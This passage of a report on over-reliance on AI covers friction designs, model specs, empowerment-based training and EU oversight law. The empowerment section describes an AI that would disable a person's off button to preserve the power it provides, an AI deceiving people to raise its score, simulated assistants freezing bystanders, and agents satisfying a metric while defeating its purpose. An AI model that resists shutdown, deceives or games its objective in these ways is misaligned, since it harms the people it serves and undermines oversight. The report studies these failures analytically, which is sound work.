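Users often dislike designs that reduce over-reliance on AI. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* describes earlier research in which people who had to consider why an AI suggestion might be wrong over-relied less than people who saw ordinary explanations. However, they often found the most effective versions frustrating or cumbersome.

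It would therefore make sense to interrupt people only where errors are likely. The accountant's system from section two was right 99.9% of the time on routine expenses and 70% of the time on the 3% that were unusual. If it asked for her own answer only on the unusual ones, and each took her six minutes, she would spend 18 minutes per hundred expenses instead of ten hours. Those three expenses would account for about nine-tenths of the system's errors. But the system would have to recognise which expenses are unusual, which is difficult.

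### Hints before solutions

A hint leaves the student to do the step the exercise is meant to teach. That may be why the assistant with safeguards did much less harm in the Turkish school trial. The main drawback of hints is the extra time they take, which is wasted if someone already knows the method and only wants the exercise finished.

Hints seem less useful for catching an AI's mistakes. *AI Watchdog* cites a study in which people relied less on wrong answers when they saw part of the AI's solution than when they saw no explanation, and least when they saw all of it. A complete solution probably gives people more chances to notice the mistake. So a student learning fractions should get a hint, but a programmer who has to approve tax software written by an agent should see all the code.

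OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) gives the example of a tutoring product whose developer has told the model to give hints. If a student asks for the full solution, the model should keep to hints because the developer's instruction outranks the student's, though the student can still ask another chatbot.

### Showing doubt where it could change the decision

An AI system could mark the parts of an answer it is unsure about, so that people know what to check. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) describes a large experiment on how fine-grained these marks should be.

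| What the system marked as uncertain | What users did |
|---|---|
| Individual words or word fragments | Agreed with the AI more often, without getting better at spotting its errors |
| Relations within the answer | Clicked fewer links, searched the web less and said they relied on the AI more, but didn't agree with it more often; felt less sure of their own final answers |
| The answer as a whole | Felt less sure of their own final answers |

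None of these results is what a designer would hope for. Perhaps a few highlighted words made the rest of the answer look verified. People who saw marks on relations seem to have relied on them instead of checking. Lower confidence could be useful if it made people look more carefully, but it could also make a competent person doubt a correct answer.

The traffic-light warnings described in section two worked better, perhaps because they came from other AI models or because the physicians who saw them had training in AI.

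Showing sources helps only if it makes checking easier. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem from scratch. This fits the rule in section two for when a check is worth making. A payroll agent that shows the relevant sentence of tax law beside each line of code might cut a ten-minute check to two minutes, while a link to a 60-page statute would save almost no time. Sources can also mislead, as they did when physicians thought a citation supported the assistant's wrong answer. In another study, people were better at verifying and correcting a data analysis when the AI broke it into steps and assumptions they could edit.

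The system also has to be selective about which uncertainties it shows. Suppose it assigns a 70% probability to a purchase being equipment rather than a repair. It should tell the accountant about this doubt if the two are taxed differently. If the firm would pay the same tax either way, warning her would only make her more likely to ignore later warnings.

### Keeping some work free of AI

A hospital could have its radiologists read scans without AI for one session a week, to keep them in practice and to find out who is struggling. The evidence that this would preserve their skill is indirect and not very encouraging. The Polish clinics followed a similar schedule, using AI on some days and not on others, and the doctors' unaided results still got worse. If that decline was a real loss of skill, regular unaided days didn't prevent it. If the Norwegian trial is the better guide, experienced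 doctors may not need the practice, at least over a few months. The case for unaided sessions is stronger for trainees, who have no earlier skill to fall back on.

Working without AI can harm the people the work serves. AI helps doctors find more adenomas, so a doctor may miss one in a patient examined on a day without it. With scans, the hospital can avoid most of this harm by running the software only after the radiologist has finished reading. The payroll company could have each programmer write code without AI for one day a month, about 5% of their working time.

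### Proposals for people who supervise agents

Mitchell and colleagues collect features like these into an inventory for people who supervise AI agents. Developers would build some of the features into the software. At the payroll company, those features might work as follows.

| Feature | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Own view first | The programmer notes how she would tax a bonus before she sees the agent's code | Stops the agent's answer from becoming her starting point |
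| Reasoning probe | Before she approves, the screen asks what evidence would change her mind | Interrupts approval by habit |
| Action gating | The agent stops before a risky change and offers several options | Replaces a yes-or-no click with a choice |
| Bounded autonomy | The agent may alter payslip layouts alone, but not tax calculations | Saves her attention for decisions that need it |
| Batch review | All the changes for one tax rule appear together | Lets her see how they fit |
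| Automated pre-checks | Software confirms that the totals add up | Leaves her only the questions that need judgment |

The organisation would be responsible for the remaining measures. Mitchell and colleagues want reviewers to regularly do the underlying task without AI, and to learn which errors to expect and how to notice their own fatigue. Reviewers would take enforced breaks, rotate between tasks and share long jobs across shifts. The person who approves an agent's work shouldn't benefit from its approval, and managers should drop output targets that reward haste.

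Managers could also measure how people review. Reviewers are probably less attentive if their reviews get shorter while approvals stay constant, or if reviews take no longer when the changes become more complex. Planting errors would test this more directly. Ten would be enough to tell section four's careful reviewer, who catches 80% of harmful changes, from the hurried one, who catches 20%. The careful reviewer would catch fewer than six only about 3% of the time, and the hurried one would catch six or more less than 1% of the time. The company would need a reliable way to remove every planted error before it affected anyone's pay.

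Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that managers could use the data to judge staff. Reviewers might also learn to satisfy the measure, for instance by leaving a change open on the screen without reading it.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper and reports no trials of the ideas in the inventory. Experiments support asking reviewers for their own judgment first, but they tested one-off decisions, not hours of work with an agent. Many of the other ideas come from research on older kinds of software. The two new ones are tracking whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise, and tracking whether an agent's writing becomes more confident and easier to skim as its reviewer tires. The paper argues that breaks, rotations and planted errors, unlike on-screen prompts, still work when the reviewer is too tired to think.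 That seems right, and it would be a good reason to test them first.

### What developers want their models to do

Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a document on how their models should behave, and train the models to follow it. Askell and Carlsmith, in *Claude's Constitution*, accept reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, so Claude can supply it unless they have said they want to improve. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should give it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

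Askell and Carlsmith also think depending on AI for information is healthy, like depending on a good doctor, provided the source is reliable and people's trust responds to its reliability. This is similar to the distinction between reliance and over-reliance in section one. They want Claude to foster "independent thinking over reliance on Claude", partly because a model that talks to so many people could make their views more alike.

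The same document warns Claude against lectures, unnecessary caveats and too many check-ins, and treats unhelpfulness as a real downside. Claude therefore has to guess, often from a single conversation, when a user would welcome some friction. This is hardest with the users who ask for the exact words to send to a partner, because they have said clearly what they want.

In its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI commits to not allowing its models to be used for "undermining human autonomy". Ordinary conversations depend more on a ranking of instructions, in which OpenAI's rules come first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that OpenAI doesn't want models to decide which instructions to obey by their own view of what is good for society, because OpenAI would then be settling moral questions for everyone. A model that followed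 this approach would probably give a direct answer to an adult who asked for one, even if a hint would teach them more. OpenAI also says it intends to optimise responses for the user's benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site".

OpenAI admits its models don't yet fully follow its Model Spec. It measured overall compliance at 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. Part of the improvement comes from judging older models by newer rules. The figures also average over the whole Spec, so a model could score 87% and still handle user dependence badly.

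Emotional dependence gets more specific attention. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* says the company has added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk* reports OpenAI's own estimate that an October 2025 update cut undesired responses in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%. This work is useful, but it concerns people who treat ChatGPT as their main emotional support and wouldn't detect an accountant who has stopped checking her expenses.

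The closest evidence for Anthropic is the study of 1.5 million Claude conversations, which wasn't designed to test compliance. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* finds significant gaps in the evidence on whether models follow their specs. Researchers could fill one gap fairly easily by sending a model the same coding request from a user with a deadline and from a user who has said they want to learn, then checking whether the second gets more teaching. They would need to repeat this over weeks of simulated conversations, since dependence rarely develops in a single conversation.

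### Who would pay for friction?

A company that adds friction may lose customers to one that doesn't. Most students in Balepur and colleagues' experiment preferred the coding agent, although its users understood their programs less well. Suppose a homework app has 100,000 subscribers who pay $10 a month, and 15% of them leave when it starts giving hints before answers. The company immediately loses $150,000 a month. Any benefit appears in exams months later, and students may well credit their teachers rather than the app.

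The *Model Spec* relies on the same competition. OpenAI gives developers broad latitude because it trusts that those who impose overly restrictive rules on users will be "less competitive in an open market". This competition should protect users from pointless restrictions, but it would also put developers at a disadvantage if their restrictions were good for users.

Schools could change this because they buy products for students to use. If a school compared the two assistants in the Turkish trial by how well students did in exams without AI, it would have a reason to pick the one with safeguards. It could also have the developer prevent students from switching off the hints-first rule. But this would cover only the school's own product, and students could still use other assistants on their phones.

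Employers have less reason to pay for AI systems that preserve workers' skills, since a worker who keeps her skills may take them to a competitor. A hospital that depends on its software has more at stake, so it could ask vendors to show how well doctors perform without the system after a year of using it, and compare products on that as well as speed.

Developers could also survey a sample of users later, perhaps after a month, to ask whether they still stand by a decision they made with the AI's help or can now do a task alone. They could then judge product changes by these answers instead of by ratings given on the spot. The results would probably look too good, because users who regretted the advice and stopped using the product would be missing from the sample.

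Letting users choose their own settings would avoid most of the paternalism. Someone learning Spanish could ask for hints for Spanish questions and direct answers for tax questions. But when she is tired, she might type "just tell me". Under the *Model Spec*, a later instruction from the same person replaces an earlier one, so that would override the setting when she most needed it. A product could delay any change to the setting until the next day. That might help people who already want to practise, but the people who dislike effort most may never turn the setting on.

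## Training AI to protect people's ability to act

Hints and pauses protect only the abilities that a product's designers thought of. Some researchers propose a more general approach in which an AI system is rewarded during training for preserving or increasing what people can do. Such a system wouldn't have to work out what anyone wants, as one built for intent alignment would. For example, a robot could help people in a blocked corridor by clearing it, without knowing where they want to go.

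Training AI to protect people's ability to act is appealing because people's goals are hard to guess. People change their minds, act against their own aims, and want things the designer never listed. A robot that guesses wrong can leave them worse off than if it had done nothing.

### Measuring options in bits

Researchers call the quantity they want to increase empowerment. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced it in 2005, treating the world as a channel that carries information from a person's actions to what happens later. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel:

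$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S' \mid s), \qquad I(A; S' \mid s) = H(S' \mid s) - H(S' \mid A, s)$$

Here *s* is the current state of the world, *A* is the person's action or series of actions, and *S′* is the state some steps later. *H* measures uncertainty in bits, so the mutual information *I* is how much knowing the person's actions reduces uncertainty about the later state. The formula uses the largest value of *I* across all possible ways *p(a)* of assigning probabilities to the available actions.

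If each action has one certain result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the person can reach, so eight reachable rooms give 3 bits. Unreliable results lower it. Someone with two buttons that open two different doors has 1 bit, but only 0.53 bits if each button opens the wrong door a tenth of the time. Empowerment measures her control over where she ends up, so it is zero if the buttons open doors at random, even though she may still end up in either room.

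Suppose a robot opens a door in an office. Ana can now reach eight places instead of four, so her empowerment rises from 2 bits to 3. But the open door blocks a corridor, so Ben can reach only two places instead of eight, and his empowerment falls from 3 bits to 1. A robot trained only to empower Ana would open the door even though their combined empowerment falls from 5 bits to 4.

### Helping without knowing the goal

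Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, trained assistants this way and tested them with real people. They added the person's empowerment to the assistant's ordinary reward, multiplied by a weight *c*:

$$R = R_{\text{original}} + c \cdot \mathcal{E}_{\text{human}}$$

Their first test took place in a gridworld, a simulated grid of squares, where a robot could move heavy blocks that surrounded a simulated person. One robot inferred the person's goal from their movements. It always succeeded when it considered only two possible goals and one was right, but its success rate fell to 55% when the real goal wasn't on its list and to 50% when it considered every square. It failed by putting a block on the real goal, after which the person waited beside the block and gave no further clues. The empowering robot always succeeded, but the person needed 4.8 steps on average, compared with 2.6 when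 the goal-inferring robot had a short list that included the real goal.

Du and colleagues then had 20 people play Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player lands a spacecraft, with a copilot that could override their controls. Calculating empowerment exactly would have been too slow, so the researchers estimated it by simulating ten random continuations from each moment and measuring how much the final positions varied. Players landed successfully 33% of the time with this copilot and 17% with one that lacked the empowerment reward. Both copilots earned rewards for successful landings, so the study tested empowerment as an addition to an ordinary goal. When the researchers gave the empowerment reward too much weight, the copilot hovered and stopped players from landing, because a craft can still go almost anywhere while it is in the air but not after it lands.

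In larger worlds, a few random simulations cover too little of what could happen. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, instead estimated "effective empowerment", the influence people have when they act as they usually do, rather than the most they could have. Their method has four steps:

1. Record the person and the assistant acting together.
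2. Train neural networks to pick out the state that really followed a given moment from states that followed other moments. One network receives the person's action and another doesn't.
3. Subtract one network's score from the other's. The difference estimates how much the person's action changed the chance of what followed. If it raised that chance from one in eight to one in two, it counts for 2 bits.
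4. Reward the assistant for making this difference large, both now and later.

Myers and colleagues prove that, over a long enough horizon, high effective empowerment guarantees people a minimum average level of success. The proof assumes that people's goals are spread evenly over all possible states, which is rarely true in practice.

They tested the method in the cooking game Overcooked, with a simulated cook that imitated human play. In three kitchens, the team scored 72, 8.4 and 91 points with the empowering assistant, compared with 59, 6.0 and 69 with one that acted at random. An assistant that tried to infer the cook's rewards did no better than the random one in two kitchens and much worse in the third, so it was a weak baseline.

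Someone who could enter any of eight rooms but always chooses the same one has 3 bits of empowerment but no effective empowerment, because an observer learns nothing new from her action. An assistant trained on effective empowerment might therefore undervalue the freedom of people with settled habits.

### Helping one person at another's expense

The office robot's mistake is common in simulation. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) placed a user, a bystander and an assistant in five-by-five grids, where the assistant could move boxes that blocked the other two. They trained the assistant to help only the user, then measured whether the bystander had less effective empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random. They generated 100 layouts for each of four sets of abilities.

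| What the assistant could do | Bystander lost empowerment: assistant trained to empower the user | Bystander lost empowerment: assistant trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

In one layout, the assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. In others, it repeatedly froze the bystander whenever the user was near. Yang and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise, whereas the empowering one already expected the bystander to move at random and so had less reason to interfere. Only the differences in the last two rows are statistically significant,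 but they show that the training objective can matter more than the layout.

These rates aren't estimates of how often real assistants would harm bystanders. The grids were tiny and crowded, and the baseline was an assistant that acted at random, which sometimes freed a trapped bystander by accident. An assistant that left the bystander trapped could therefore count as disempowering them, although many people would call that a failure to help.

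Yang and colleagues trained an assistant to increase the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They used 110 further layouts. The user-only assistant had disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The new assistant raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached significantly fewer goals. The assistant also has to know what each bystander can do, which would be difficult in a busy office.

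A robot that maximized the sum of Ana's and Ben's bits would keep the office door shut, because opening it lowers the total from 5 bits to 4. But if the door led Ana to 32 places instead of eight, opening it would raise the total to 6 bits, and the robot would do so however badly Ben fared.

### A formula for everyone's power

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, designed an objective that gives more weight to people with little power. They count the goals a person could achieve, whatever her actual goals are, and build the measure in three stages:

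$$W_h = \log_2 \sum_{g} p_h(g)^{\zeta}$$

$$U = -\Big(\sum_h 2^{-\xi W_h}\Big)^{\eta}$$

$$V = \mathbb{E}\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t\, U_t$$

In the first line, *p_h(g)* is the probability that person *h* would achieve goal *g* if she pursued it, and *W_h* is her power in bits. Setting *ζ* to 2 rewards reliability, so a choice between two certain outcomes gives her 1 bit of power, while a choice between two coin tosses, each with two outcomes of its own, gives her 0 bits. The second line combines everyone's power at one moment, and the third adds up the expected results over time, with *γ* giving later moments less weight. The AI chooses actions with a higher *V* more often, but doesn't always choose the highest. Heitzig and Potham avoid full maximisation because their measure probably misses some aspects of power, which an AI that fully maximised it might sacrifice.

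They chose the second line to stop an AI from concentrating power in a few hands. Each additional bit counts for less the more power a person already has. Making *η* greater than 1 similarly discourages an AI from sacrificing people's power at one time to increase it at another. With *ξ* = 1, the office robot would compare these sums, where lower is better:

| Door | Ana's places | Ben's places | Total bits | Sum of 2^(−W) |
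|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shut | 4 | 8 | 5 | 0.375 |
| Open | 8 | 2 | 4 | 0.625 |
| Open, with more rooms behind it | 32 | 2 | 6 | 0.531 |

No number of rooms for Ana would justify opening the door, because Ben's loss alone brings the sum to at least 0.5.

Heitzig and Potham set *ξ* to 1 to protect a person's last choice between two things. No gain to one other person who already has at least that much power can outweigh its loss. But the protection weakens as more people gain. If a million others have 1 bit each, giving each about a millionth of a bit more would outweigh one person's last choice. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) gives the general rule that the protection holds against gains to *k* such people only if *k* is at most 2^*ξ* − 1. Protecting one person against a million would take a *ξ* of about 20, and the score would then depend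 almost entirely on whoever had the least power.

The 2026 paper derives its formulas from stated principles. One is that moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one should raise the total. The paper also gives a goal less weight the longer it takes to achieve. This discounting affects how often an AI should ask for confirmation. If a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time, an AI following the 2025 version would ask her twice before acting, while one following the 2026 version would ask once. One question raises the chance that the AI does what she wanted from 90% to about 99%.

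### Options that matter and options that harm

All of these measures count options without weighting them by importance. If a person's choices are independent of one another, losing a choice between two election candidates lowers her score by 1 bit, and doubling the number of coffees on sale raises it by 1 bit. The score also depends on how finely the AI divides up the world, so a warehouse with a thousand numbered shelves could add more to it than the only exit from a burning building.

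A designer could give some goals more weight than others. Heitzig and Potham suggest that an AI could start without knowing people's goals and gradually learn which are likely. This would probably make the AI more useful, but it would also bring back the guessing that the approach was meant to avoid.

People also often want to give up options. Myers and colleagues point out that having a child limits where a family can go on holiday, but nobody wants an assistant that discourages people from having children. An assistant that treated every marriage or mortgage as a loss because it reduces a person's options would make the same mistake as the hovering lunar lander.

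More options can also make people less able to get what they want. Suppose a person is 20 times as likely to pick the option she wants as any other single option. In Heitzig and Potham's measure, she gets 1.8 bits from five options and 2.4 from 19, but only 1.5 from 100, because she then picks the wrong one so often. An AI using their measure would therefore offer her about 19. Channel capacity doesn't account for such mistakes and keeps rising with the number of options.

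The right number of options depends on the AI's model of the person. If she is actually only four times as likely to pick the option she wants as any other option, she will get what she wants from a menu of 19 only 18% of the time, and she would be better off with three options. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce "convenient" models of people that make the AI's help look more effective than it is.

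Some options are dangerous in themselves. In another of their examples, an AI can give someone a pill that would put her in a permanent coma. With typical settings, the AI hands over the pill only if it estimates that the chance of her taking it at any given step is below about one in a million. Most people would approve of this caution, but the same calculation could lead an AI to withhold alcohol or a motorbike from an adult who wanted them.

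An AI could increase people's measured power by deceiving them. Heitzig and Potham describe two people who would each achieve their goal 75% of the time if both gave in. Left to themselves, one would hold out and always succeed, while the other would give in and succeed a third of the time. If the AI makes each of them wrongly believe that the other will hold out, both give in, and the AI's score improves. False beliefs like these are one form of situational disempowerment in the study of Claude conversations. Heitzig and Potham propose a penalty for them, but think it isn't clear that the AI's behaviour is always undesirable.

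### Power that depends on the AI

An AI trained to protect a person's power has a reason to stop her from switching it off if it provides much of that power. In an example from Heitzig and Potham, a person has the equivalent of 100 options with the AI's help, and at each step there is a 1% chance that she presses a pause button and a 1% chance that she presses a destroy button. The AI would usually leave the pause button working, because a pause is temporary, but disable the destroy button. If the chance of her pressing the destroy button were only 0.1%, the AI would leave both working, but only if she would still have at least about 92 options without it. Such an AI is at best partly corrigible, and it becomes harder to remove as people depend on it more, whereas the invented hospital would need an AI that becomes easier to remove.

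The measure can also reward dependence directly, since it counts what people can do with the AI's help. Suppose a radiology department can do 16 kinds of work with its AI and four without it. Regular practice without the AI would raise the second number to 12, but it would also slow the department down, lowering the first to 15. If the AI assumes it will never fail, it scores the department higher without the practice.

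To fix this, Heitzig and Potham suggest making the AI assume a small chance that it will start acting at random or even against people's power. If we treat the department as one person, set *ξ* and *η* to 1, and assume that a failure only removes the AI's help, practice scores higher once the assumed chance of failure exceeds about 2.4%. This seems the most useful idea in either paper for preventing over-reliance, but someone would have to choose that chance, and a vendor would have a reason to set it low.

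The fix wouldn't prevent relative disempowerment. An AI that shares its research findings might still gain more power than people do, because it might understand many findings that they can't use. The formula counts only human power, so its score would keep rising while people's share of influence fell. Heitzig and Potham think it's debatable whether this is a problem if people are in fact gaining power. Kulveit and colleagues would presumably consider it a problem, since people with a small share of influence may be unable to defend what they have.

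### Beyond small simulated worlds

Heitzig and Potham tested their objective in a gridworld with one robot and one simulated person behind a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, without being told where the person wanted to go. With only one person in the grid, the test couldn't show whether the formula divides power well between people. The 2026 paper adds proofs but no experiments, and leaves methods for larger worlds to later work.

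Language models are harder to train this way, because nobody can list all the states a conversation might lead to. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) tests related behaviour without calculating empowerment. In its tests on learning, a simulated student asks for guidance but not the answer, and a model scores well if it helps without giving the answer away. These tests show whether a model respects a request for hints, but not whether it would protect the abilities of someone who hadn't asked it to.

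In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to an assistant that suggests code as a programmer types. They reasoned that typing predictable code gives people little influence over the finished program. A language model estimated how predictable each continuation was, and the assistant learned to write until the code became hard to predict, then leave the next decision to the programmer. The predictability estimate is a rough stand-in for empowerment, based on an upper limit on the influence of a single action.

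In a blind comparison, 18 people used the empowering assistant and the same model without this training for 15 minutes each, and 78% said they would prefer the empowering one in practice. They accepted 8.1% of its suggestions and 6.2% of the other's, and deleted less of what they had accepted from it. Its suggestions were also fewer and about half as long, so people may have just liked being interrupted less. But brevity can't fully explain the method's results, because with simulated programmers, a small model trained this way solved more than twice as many problems as the best alternative, even though some of the alternatives also kept their suggestions short.

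All the tasks were competition puzzles, where the goal is fixed and the programmer's main decision is how to reach it. In other work, predictable code can contain an important choice, such as how to tax a bonus, and the assistant would fill in that code without stopping.

Ellis and colleagues measured whether people liked the assistant and used its code, not whether they understood the result or could have written it alone. Researchers could find out by quizzing both groups afterwards without AI, as Shen and Tamkin did with programmers learning a new library.

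## Laws, taxes and institutions meant to preserve human influence

An AI assistant trained to leave its user in charge can't stop her employer from cutting the staff who check the assistant's work. Laws and taxes could influence that decision. To know where to use them, governments would have to measure how much people depend on AI, and most of the useful data doesn't exist yet.

### Measuring dependence

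One possible measure is AI's share of economic output, counted separately from the shares that go to workers and to other capital. A rise would show that income was moving to AI's owners. A falling labour share can't show that by itself, because higher rents or monopoly profits could also cause it. But AI's share could stay small while dependence grew. A payroll company that takes in $20 million a year and pays $200,000 for AI agents spends only 1% of its revenue on them, even if it can't run without them. If the agents became cheaper, that percentage would fall further. National accounts also don't separate AI's earnings from those of other software and equipment.

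Regulators could also count the share of major decisions, such as refusing a loan or closing a factory, that organisations make without a person. This would show how far they had handed over control, but a hurried approval would still count as a human decision. Recording how often reviewers change something would help a little, although a low rate could mean either that the AI is good or that reviewers aren't reading its decisions. The nearest existing figures are Google's and OpenAI's estimates of how much of their own work still needs a person, and each company chose what to count.

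If AI drafts more of the law, people may lose the ability to follow it. A government could test this each year by giving a sample of residents the text of a law and asking them to work out, without AI, whether they qualify for a benefit. Formulas that score sentence length would cost less, but drafters could improve their scores just by splitting sentences. Governments rarely test whether ordinary people understand a law, so they would first need a baseline, which might be low. For example, the EU AI Act's human oversight duty is in Article 14, but the date it takes effect is in Article 113, which a later law amended.

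The most direct test of whether an organisation can work without its AI is a drill, such as pausing a payroll company's agents for a week. Drills overstate readiness if managers announce them in advance or hold them in quiet months. Individual drills can also miss weaknesses that organisations share. If ten payroll companies all plan to call in the same 50 contract programmers, each could pass its own drill, but a failure at a shared AI supplier would leave them competing for those programmers. The Digital Operational Resilience Act already requires EU banks to test their continuity plans, but those tests mostly cover restoring or replacing computer systems rather than doing the work without them.

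Combining measures of human agency, wellbeing and economic stability into one target would be risky. Kandasamy (2026), in *The Human Utility Factor*, surveyed 32 AI governance frameworks and found that none sets a measurable limit on job displacement across a whole economy. Kandasamy proposes a single score covering all three measures. In simulations, however, some AI agents trained to raise the score settled on heavy automation with little redistribution, which satisfied the metric even though it defeated the metric's purpose.

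### The EU's duty of human oversight

The best-known legal duty to keep people in control is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which covers systems the Act classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the text as amended in July 2026, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to:

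- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- stay aware of automation bias, which the article describes as "automatically relying or over-relying" on the output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse it, or decide not to use the system at all;
- stop the system safely, with a button or something similar.

The article sets stricter rules for systems that identify people remotely, for instance from their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

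Article 14 is mostly about what the provider builds. Article 26 covers the organisation that uses the system, which must assign oversight to competent, trained staff with enough authority, as *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) explains. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers doesn't properly address design and context as causes of automation bias, and that the duty to make people aware of the bias will be hard to enforce. A vendor can warn radiologists about automation bias in the manual and on the screen, but the hospital decides how long they get for each scan.

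Even so, Article 14 improves on the EU's older data protection law, which restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing". *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) points out that an organisation can appear to meet that rule by having a person rubber-stamp the results. Effective oversight under Article 14 doesn't require a person to take part in every decision. That makes sense, since the payroll company's four reviewers caught more harmful changes when they read only the riskiest ones carefully.

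None of this applies yet. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the European Parliament and Council adopted it in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

| High-risk systems | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

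According to the regulation, late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities made compliance more burdensome than lawmakers had expected. The regulation also weakened a separate duty on AI literacy. Organisations must still take measures to help their staff learn about AI, but they no longer have to ensure that staff understand it well enough.

Systems already in use on these dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Suppose the invented hospital is private, is in the EU and bought its scan reader in 2026. The duty might never apply to that system, because if the vendor only changed the threshold for reporting a finding, that might not count as a significant design change. The payroll company's coding agents probably wouldn't count as high-risk.

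### Does required oversight improve decisions?

Nobody can yet measure the effect of Article 14, but researchers have tested its assumption that people will catch a system's mistakes. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues studied 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who made hiring and lending decisions with AI recommendations. According to EU Policy Lab (2025), the participants were as likely to follow an AI system programmed for fairness as one that wasn't. The fair system reduced gender bias but didn't eliminate it. In this experiment, the developers' design choices mattered more than having a person there to correct the system.

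*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an older experiment in which Green and Chen gave people the files of defendants awaiting trial, with or without a computer's risk score. The score didn't make the participants' decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial gap in those decisions.

*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* also cites a study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on scans, and automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI help. This figure is a share of errors, not an error rate, so it can be high even when AI reduces errors overall. If AI cut a group's errors from 20 to 11, and five of those 11 came from following the AI, the share would also be 45.5%.

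These studies are evidence against assuming that a human overseer makes a decision fair or accurate. They are weaker evidence against the AI Act as a whole, because it also requires suitable tools under Article 14 and trained staff with enough authority under Article 26, and the researchers didn't set out to test either. It may be harder to tell whether an organisation complies. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that traditional compliance tests can't easily check whether oversight is effective. It adds that Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa already enforce similar but less specific rules. Article 14 doesn't set a minimum review time or a share of errors that reviewers must catch, but regulators could ask for the results of planted-error tests like those in section eight.

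### Taxing the use of AI

Taxes could make organisations slower to replace people with AI, or make up for the revenue that governments lose when people are replaced. Irwin and colleagues propose a token tax. Tokens are the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes, and AI companies usually bill by the token. At a rate of 10%, a company would owe the government ten cents on each dollar it billed, and would probably pass on some of the tax in higher prices. The money would go to the country where the customer uses the AI, so companies couldn't avoid the tax by moving data centres to a tax haven, and countries without AI companies would get revenue too.

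Irwin and colleagues mainly want to make up for lost taxes on wages. A government could also spend the money on payments to people who lose their jobs, or on subsidies for human workers in important sectors, which might help preserve skills.

A token tax would need a high rate to replace the tax that workers pay. The bookkeeper in section seven earned $40,000 and paid $8,000 of it in tax. If AI does her job with $5,000 of tokens a year, a 10% tax raises $500. Replacing the full $8,000 would take a rate of 160%, and AI would still cost only $13,000, about a third of her wage. Without a token tax, however, her employer saves $35,000. If it kept this as profit and paid 20% tax on it, the government would recover $7,000. The case for a token tax is therefore strongest where companies can hide their profits from ordinary taxes.

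The proposal also leaves a large gap, because Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumption and exempt AI that one business sells to another, to avoid discouraging investment. The bookkeeper's employer is a business, so the tokens it uses to replace her would presumably be exempt and raise no revenue. The exemption conflicts with the usual purpose of a robot tax, which is to stop the tax system from favouring machines over workers. A government could drop the exemption, but taxing a business input tends to distort how companies produce things.

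Companies could avoid the tax in several ways.

| How to avoid it | Proposed answer | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Report too few tokens, or leave out the hidden ones a model uses for reasoning | The cloud company that runs the model checks the count | Some AI developers own the cloud company |
| Pass off one model as another | Software marks or secure hardware that identify the model | Researchers are still developing these |
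| Under-report in ways nobody can prove | Charge for the average use of that type of model, as Norway does with oil prices | Heavy users can still under-report down to the average |
| Run a free model on one's own computers | A registry of advanced chips | There is no sale to tax, and the registry would need international support |

Irwin and colleagues admit that no one yet knows how to check token counts from outside or how to set average rates. For now, auditors would need to see inside the models, and companies would resist this to protect their trade secrets.

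Governments could tax computing operations instead of tokens, which would be easier to audit. Irwin and colleagues object that this tax would shrink as models became more efficient, whereas a token tax on 1,000 words of output would stay the same. But the token tax would stay the same only if it were a fixed charge per token. Their own example is a percentage of the price, so if the price halved, the revenue would too.

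They would pass the law early, before governments lose interest in their citizens' welfare, but phase it in only once AI profits become enormous. The delay addresses much of the worry about discouraging innovation, but it also gives AI companies years to lobby for repeal.

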